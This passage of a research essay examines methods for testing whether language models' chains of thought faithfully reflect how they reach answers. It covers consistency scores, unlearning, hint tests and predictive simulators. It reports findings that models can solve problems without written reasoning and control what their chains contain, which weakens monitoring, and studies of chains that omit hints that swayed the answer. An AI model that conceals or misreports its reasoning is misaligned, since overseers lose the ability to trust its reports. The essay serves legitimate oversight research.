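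*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a different result for another robot-control model, DeepThinkVLA. Replacing the model's reasoning, even with corrected versions, had no detectable effect on how often it completed tasks, although the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. The model's developers had used reinforcement learning to make its actions depend more on its reasoning.

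## What a consistency score shows about faithfulness

Suppose 9 of 10 new chains match the original, and someone concludes that the original chain is faithful. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Most of the new chains reach the similarity threshold.
2. Chains that reach the threshold make the same argument.
3. A model that makes the same argument each time also reaches its answer in the same way each time.
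4. The argument describes the way the model reaches its answer.

Premise 1 is a measurement, and enough samples can make it reliable. Premise 2 often fails. For example, the two chains about Tsutomu Seki scored 0.916 even though they disagreed about the document. However, a researcher can check the key fact separately.

Premise 3 infers the model's process from the text it writes. But a model could take Cervantes's birthplace from the document in one run, recall it from training in the next, and write "He was born in Spain" both times. Premise 4 is the main difficulty, because it amounts to saying that the chain is faithful. The test compares chains only with one another, not with the process that produced the answer, so even a perfect score can't establish this premise.

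### Two counterexamples

Imagine a model that writes the same argument for every question: "I weighed the available sources, and they agree on one country." It actually answers with whichever country appears nearest to the word "born" in the document, without weighing any sources. Its consistency score is still 1.0 after any edit. When an edit changes Spain to Portugal, its answer changes too, so it also gets 1.0 on Zhao and colleagues' product, which rewards chains that match even though the answers differ.

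A developer could produce something like this by accident. Pres and colleagues, who want developers to train models for consistency, warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure in degenerate ways, such as by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They suggest also rewarding helpful and specific answers during training.

Suppose a model compares the document with its stored knowledge and accurately reports each step. Its original chain reads "The document gives Spain, which agrees with what I know." After the edit, it writes "The document gives Portugal. I remember Alcalá de Henares, which is in Spain. The instructions tell me to use the document, so I will answer Portugal, although I think it is wrong." If all ten new chains have a similarity of about 0.7 to the original, the score at a threshold of 0.8 is 0, even though every chain is faithful. The new chains differ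 from the original because the model's reasoning changed.

A high score is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for faithfulness. It could still be evidence if faithful chains scored high more often than unfaithful ones. For example, if 60 per cent of faithful chains and 20 per cent of unfaithful ones scored above 0.8, a score above 0.8 would triple the odds that a chain is faithful. If both rates were 60 per cent, the score would not change the odds. Zhao and colleagues did not measure either rate.

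### Hidden causes shared by the chain and the answer

The causal formula behind Zhao and colleagues' method might seem to close the gap between the chain and the process, because it treats the chain as the route from the question to the answer. But the formula assumes this route and does not test it. A front-door adjustment needs three conditions:

- The question affects the answer only through the chain.
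- No hidden factor influences both the question and the chain.
- No hidden factor influences both the chain and the answer, except through the question.

Miao and colleagues argue that the model's biases also shape the chains it writes. If so, the conditions about hidden factors fail. In their example, GPT-4o mini had to work out when the party controlling the House of Representatives took control of the Senate. The document gave the correct date, January 2015, but also mentioned a reform bill that the Senate passed in 2010. The model's chain stated that the Republicans took control of both houses in January 2015, but then named the Democrats as the party in question and gave 2010 as the year. Miao and colleagues say the distracting sentence amplified the model's internal bias. A reading error could look the same, but in either case the mistake was already in the chain.

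A shared cause can make a chain look influential when it has no influence. Suppose a model associates old novels with Spain in half of its runs. In those runs, the association makes the model write a chain about Spain and, separately, answer "Spain". In the other runs, the document produces both a chain about Portugal and the answer "Portugal". The chain and the answer always agree, so an estimate based on these runs would imply that the chain fully controls the answer, but swapping the chains would not change any answers. Real models are not this extreme, since inserted chains often did change the answer in Li and colleagues' crossed experiment, but researchers had to insert chains to find that out.

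Miao and colleagues try to fix the problem by replacing the chain with sentences from the document. This only reduces the problem, because a model still calculates which sentences are informative and still writes chains before the final vote. They assume in their formal proof that the chosen sentences reduce bias, so the main evidence for the method is its modest gain in accuracy.

### Solving problems without a written chain

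The remaining condition is that the question affects the answer only through the chain. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, point out that tests that change the input or the chain also depend on this condition, and cite experiments in which language models rarely met it.

As models have improved at working without a chain of thought, it has become harder to assume that they rely on the chain they write. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In one of its tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, though the problems would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. For earlier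 models, the limit was problems that would take an estimated 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar figure from a wider set of tasks. It estimates that, without a chain of thought, Astra can complete half of the tasks that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. To get a usable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without these, the estimate from the short-answer tasks was 2.5 hours.

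One of the benchmarks, especially relevant to the context test, requires a series of look-ups, each depending on the one before. Astra answered every question correctly, including those with ten look-ups, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-5.5. The *Don Quixote* question needs only two look-ups, from the book to its author and from the author to his birthplace, so a model like Astra could reach the answer "Spain" before writing the first word of its chain of thought.

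The same researchers found that meaningless text can improve Astra's answers. When they added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, its score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. In Lanham and colleagues' 2023 experiments, replacing the chain with rows of dots had given no such benefit. When a chain raises accuracy, researchers can no longer assume that its content is the reason, since the extra length alone might help.

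OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links a model's ability to reason without a chain to how developers build it. Models that predict text better after their initial training tend to have more of this ability, and some architecture changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its chain contains. The researchers consider both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect chains to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

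These results weaken a common reason for trusting chains, which is that the model could not have reached the answer any other way. That reason was always weak for short factual questions, and it is now weak for fairly difficult mathematics too. A model may still rely on a chain when it writes one, just as someone who can add up a bill in their head may still use paper and rely on what they wrote.

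### The objection that these tests measure self-consistency

Tutek and colleagues object more generally to tests that change the prompt or the chain, crediting the main point to a 2024 paper by Parcalabescu and Frank. They argue that these tests measure self-consistency, meaning agreement between a model's output and the text in its context. A faithful chain also has to agree with the model's internal knowledge and computation, which these tests do not change.

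Suppose a researcher deletes "He was born in Spain" from a chain and the model still answers "Spain". The deleted sentence might have been irrelevant, or the model might have used it originally and then recalled the same fact from its parameters once it was gone, in which case the test makes the chain look less important than it was. If the researcher instead changes the sentence to "He was born in France", the model may copy "France" even though it would normally have relied on its parameters, and the chain then looks more important than it was.

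The context test has the same weakness. Changing Spain to Portugal in the document doesn't change what the model learned in training, so the researcher can't see how the model would answer if the document were its only source.

### Removing knowledge from the model

Tutek and colleagues propose changing the model instead. Their method, Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR), works as follows:

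1. The model answers a multiple-choice question and writes a chain, which the researchers split into steps.
2. They take a copy of the model and train it to make one of the steps less probable. They adjust only one group of parameters in each layer, where earlier research suggests that models store facts.
3. They ask the altered copy for an answer without a chain.
4. They repeat this with a fresh copy for each step.

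A chain counts as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. Each step also gets a finer score equal to the fall in the probability of the original answer. If unlearning "Cervantes was born in Spain" lowered the probability of "Spain" from 0.9 to 0.4, the step would score 0.5.

A damaged model might also change its answers, so the method needs controls. The researchers measured how far the probability of the unlearned step fell, how many of the model's answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and whether its score on a general knowledge test changed. For two Llama models and Mistral 7B, the probability of the step fell by 21 to 72 per cent on average, depending on the model and dataset. Between 94.8 and 98.3 per cent of the other answers stayed the same, and the general knowledge scores changed by at most 0.2 points. The researchers did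 not try to reduce the probability to zero, because that would probably damage the model's fluency.

Unlearning a step often changed the answer, and new chains written by the altered models also tended to support different answers. However, people who read the original chains did not find the most influential steps plausible as explanations, so a reader's impression of a chain is a poor guide to which steps matter.

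A changed answer is much better evidence about faithfulness than an unchanged one. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the step, but it is also possible that unlearning failed to remove the relevant knowledge or that the model had another way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound on how often chains are faithful.

FUR tests whether the knowledge in a step affects the answer, which is slightly different from testing whether the model used the written step. The altered copy of the model answers without a chain, so the method can't detect cases where writing the chain changed the answer. It also needs access to the model's parameters and a separate round of training for every step.

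Combining unlearning with the context test would help show whether stored knowledge is the reason a model's answer stays the same after the document is edited, which neither method can show alone. Suppose a model keeps answering "Spain" after the document changes to Portugal. The researcher could make the model unlearn Cervantes's birthplace and ask again with the same edited document. If the model now answers "Portugal", its stored knowledge probably produced the earlier answer. The researcher should not use a line such as "The answer is Spain" for the unlearning, because that could make the word "Spain" less probable whatever the model knows about Cervantes.

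### What a behavioural test can still refute

The self-consistency objection applies to the conclusion that a whole chain is faithful. It is weaker when the test is used only to check one claim in the chain.

When a model writes "The document gives his birthplace as Spain, so the answer is Spain", it implies that it would have answered differently if the document had given a different birthplace. If a researcher changes every mention of Spain to Portugal and 97 of 100 new answers are still "Spain", that implication is false. The researcher can see that the document did not determine the answer without knowing how the model produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg thought their prediction assumption was most useful for this kind of disproof.

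The edit has to target the claim being tested. Pres and colleagues describe tests that identify the factors a chain of thought presents as decisive, then change those factors in the prompt. If the chain cites the document for the birthplace, changing the publication date can't refute that claim.

If the answer stays the same after even a well-aimed edit, this shows that the answer didn't depend on the document, but it doesn't rule out that the model used the document the first time. The model may have used the document when it agreed with the model's memory, then switched to memory when the two conflicted. An invented author, as in Yun and colleagues' fictional paragraphs, would prevent this because the model would have no memory of the author to switch to.

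If the answers do change to "Portugal", the claim has passed one test, but the model may still have written its chain of thought to fit the answer.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A chain can also leave out an influence without stating anything false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers often mistake such omissions for unfaithfulness. A model's computation is spread across many parallel operations, and a short text has to leave most of it out.

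They started with a hint test like Young's, which counts a chain as unfaithful if it never mentions a hint that changed the answer. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a piece of metadata, or a pattern of black squares next to the suggested options. The test counted at least 80 per cent of chains as unfaithful for each of their three models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B), and nearly all chains when the hint was metadata or black squares.

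Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed. In one, they replaced the chain with three dots and counted the chain as faithful if the answer changed. With the professor's hint, about 20 to 40 per cent of Llama 3.2 3B's chains passed, but usually less than 20 per cent did for the other two models. In the other test, FUR, at least half of the chains they could examine passed for Llama 3.2 3B with every dataset and hint. The results for Llama 3 8B were similar in all but two cases, and Gemma's rates were lower.

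These results show that the hint test and FUR measure different things, but they don't show that the omissions were harmless. FUR applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain, so the model didn't need the chains that passed to reach its answers. A chain can also contain a fact that affects the answer and still leave out the hint that determined it.

The researchers also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 chains per question, kept those that switched to the hinted answer, and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint:

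faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of chains kept, *c* is the number that mention the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With the professor's hint, Gemma's average reached almost 0.9 for 16 chains, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, extra chains made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava think a rising rate suggests incompleteness and a flat one suggests real unfaithfulness.

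This interpretation is generous to the models. If each chain had only a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it about 81 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), yet someone who read a single chain would find no mention of it nine times out of ten. The measure shows that a model can mention the hint, but it is much weaker evidence of whether any one chain is complete.

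The distinction between omissions and false statements is still useful for the context test, where a chain may leave out the source of the birthplace or give the wrong source. Frequent omissions with few false statements would suggest asking the model for more detail, while the opposite pattern would be a reason to distrust what it writes. Researchers can report the two rates separately with little extra work because they already record the source given in each chain.

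### Predicting answers from the chain

If a chain describes how a model reached its answer, reading it should help someone predict the model's answers when the evidence changes. This test is stricter than similarity and gives the right result for both counterexamples. The stock argument doesn't help the reader predict the model's answer after an edit. The faithful model's chain mentions the document, so the reader can predict that the answer will change to Portugal.

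Hase and Potts use a model, called the simulator, as the reader. The simulator might also guess correctly without the chain, so it makes each prediction both with and without it. If it is right on 85 of 100 questions with the chain and 70 without it, the chain has added 15 points. For one set of tests, they generated related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least" or substituting another entity. They kept only those where the simulator disagreed with the model about the correct answer, so that the simulator would have to rely on the chain.

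For prompts with a persuasive cue, accuracy would be misleading. The cues that Hase and Potts reserved for testing changed gpt-oss-120b's answer only 16 per cent of the time, so a simulator that never reported any influence would be right in 84 per cent of cases. They used this measure instead:

G-mean = √(share of real influences detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

The simulator that never reports an influence scores 0. One that detects 80 per cent of the influences and correctly reports none in 80 per cent of the other answers scores 0.8.

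Training models to write more predictive chains of thought raised the G-mean by 35 points but accuracy on the related questions by only 2. This training worked better than describing the test to the model or asking for more reasoning effort. Larger models were not more faithful before training, but they gained more from it.

The gap between 35 and 2 points suggests that the models mostly learned to report a particular kind of influence. During training, they rewrote their unpredictive chains to state that the cue had affected them. The improvement did not carry over to cues against an answer, which is hard to explain if the chains had become more faithful in general. Researchers who use prediction to audit chains should therefore include kinds of edits that the model was not trained on.

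Prediction is also a behavioural test, so Tutek and colleagues' objection still applies. An accurate rule in the chain, such as "I follow the document", may predict every answer without describing how the model finds the relevant fact or comes to rely on it.

### Tasks where researchers know the possible mechanisms

The arithmetic experiments by Wang and colleagues come closer to testing the mechanism, because a model has only two plausible ways to reach the answer. In the line 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, a "stepwise" model calculates the answer from the middle step, and a "skip-step" model ignores that step.

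If the researchers replace 18 with 30, the stepwise answer becomes 30 − 19 = 11, but the skip-step answer stays at 96. Without such a change, a model with a high or even perfect consistency score could be using either route.

Models trained on error-free lines could have learned to compute the answer from either the original expression or the middle step, but they learned to rely on the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training favouring the simpler rule, since the middle step needs only one operation and the original expression needs two. In support of this, models were less likely to skip the step when the original expression had three operations.

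With moderate errors in the data, a model could change its method during training. It first learned the format, then reasoned step by step, then went through a mixed phase, and finally skipped the step. Its uncertainty about the answer rose temporarily in the mixed phase, when the expression and the step could lead to different answers. A test result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next, even if the chains look the same.

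These models had three layers and learned only arithmetic with numbers from 0 to 96. Large language models can combine memory, documents and written steps in ways that are neither stepwise nor skip-step. Researchers can still use arithmetic tasks like these to check whether a faithfulness test works, by running it on models whose route they have already established. If a consistency score couldn't distinguish stepwise from skip-step models here, it would be hard to trust on larger models.

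### How tests of this kind compare with human judgement

Another way to check a test is to compare it with human labels. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions covered logic, common misconceptions, mathematics and biology. Two specialists labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful and discussed their disagreements. The researchers then tried 11 automatic methods of finding the unfaithful chains.

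Five of these are counterfactual methods, which change something and check whether the answer changes. The table gives F1 scores for these five and for two methods that use a language model to judge the chain. F1 combines the share of unfaithful chains that a method flags with the share of flagged chains that are actually unfaithful, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages cover all 16 combinations of model and question set.

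| Method | Average F1 | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32.2 | 10.1 | 46.8 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 33.8 | 14.3 | 59.3 |
| Removing steps | 36.1 | 13.2 | 66.7 |
| Paraphrasing the chain | 39.6 | 20.0 | 51.7 |
| Asking for the answer early | 40.9 | 10.7 | 63.2 |
| Adding mistakes | 44.9 | 15.4 | 66.7 |
| Model judges each step | 54.6 | 36.7 | 72.3 |
| Model judges the whole chain | 62.3 | 41.6 | 79.2 |

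Most of the counterfactual methods did only slightly better than guessing. Adding mistakes worked best on mathematics problems, where it reached 66.7 for Llama and 59.2 for Qwen. Shen and colleagues suggest that each step there tends to affect the answer, while a chain about facts, like the *Don Quixote* chain, often contains remarks that a researcher can change without any effect.

The comparison is weaker evidence against counterfactual tests than it looks, because the specialists could not observe the models' real reasoning and had to base their labels on visible signs. The most common signs were skipped steps (24 per cent) and selective explanations (20 per cent). A model that judges the chain has an advantage because it sees the same text and can look for the same signs. A counterfactual method might correctly detect that a tidy chain had no effect on the answer and still be marked wrong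 because the specialists had labelled the chain as faithful.

The labels may also partly measure the quality of the reasoning. The specialists judged 23 per cent of the 790 chains with correct answers to be unfaithful, compared with 52 per cent of the 393 with wrong answers. Han and colleagues found only a weak link between accuracy and faithfulness when they measured faithfulness with inserted arguments instead of human labels.

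None of the 11 methods edits a supporting document and resamples the chain, so the benchmark doesn't measure the accuracy of the context test. But its results suggest that a single behavioural score is a poor basis for judging whether an individual chain is faithful.

### Interpreting patterns of results

The table applies when the researcher has checked the edited documents and recorded each chain's key fact, stated source and answer.

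| Result | What it supports | What it does not support | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score after an irrelevant edit, same answer | The argument is stable under that change | The model used the document | Make a relevant edit |
| High score after a relevant edit, with the new fact and the new answer | The model followed the context | The written steps produced the answer | Give the model the old chain with the new document |
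| High score after a relevant edit, with the old answer and a chain that credits the document | The chain misreports the edited document, and the answer did not depend on the changed fact | The model never used the document before the edit | Repeat with an invented author |
| High score after a relevant edit, with the old answer and no stated source | The answer did not depend on the changed fact | The model concealed its source | Unlearn the stored fact, then ask again with the edited document |
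| Low score after a relevant edit, high same-context baseline | The edit changed the chains | The original chain was unfaithful | Read the new chains and check whether they explain the change |
| Low score after the edit, low same-context baseline | The chains vary a great deal, or the threshold is too strict | The edit had any effect | Compare extracted claims and generate more chains |
| A reader predicts new answers better with the chain than without it | The chain contains information about the model's behaviour | The chain describes the internal process | Try kinds of edit that the model has not met in training |
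| Unlearning a step changes the answer, while other answers stay the same | The knowledge in that step affects the answer | The rest of the chain is faithful, or the model needed to write the step | Change the written step and leave the model alone |
| Unlearning a step changes nothing | Very little | The chain is unfaithful | Check that the step became less probable, and look for another route to the answer |
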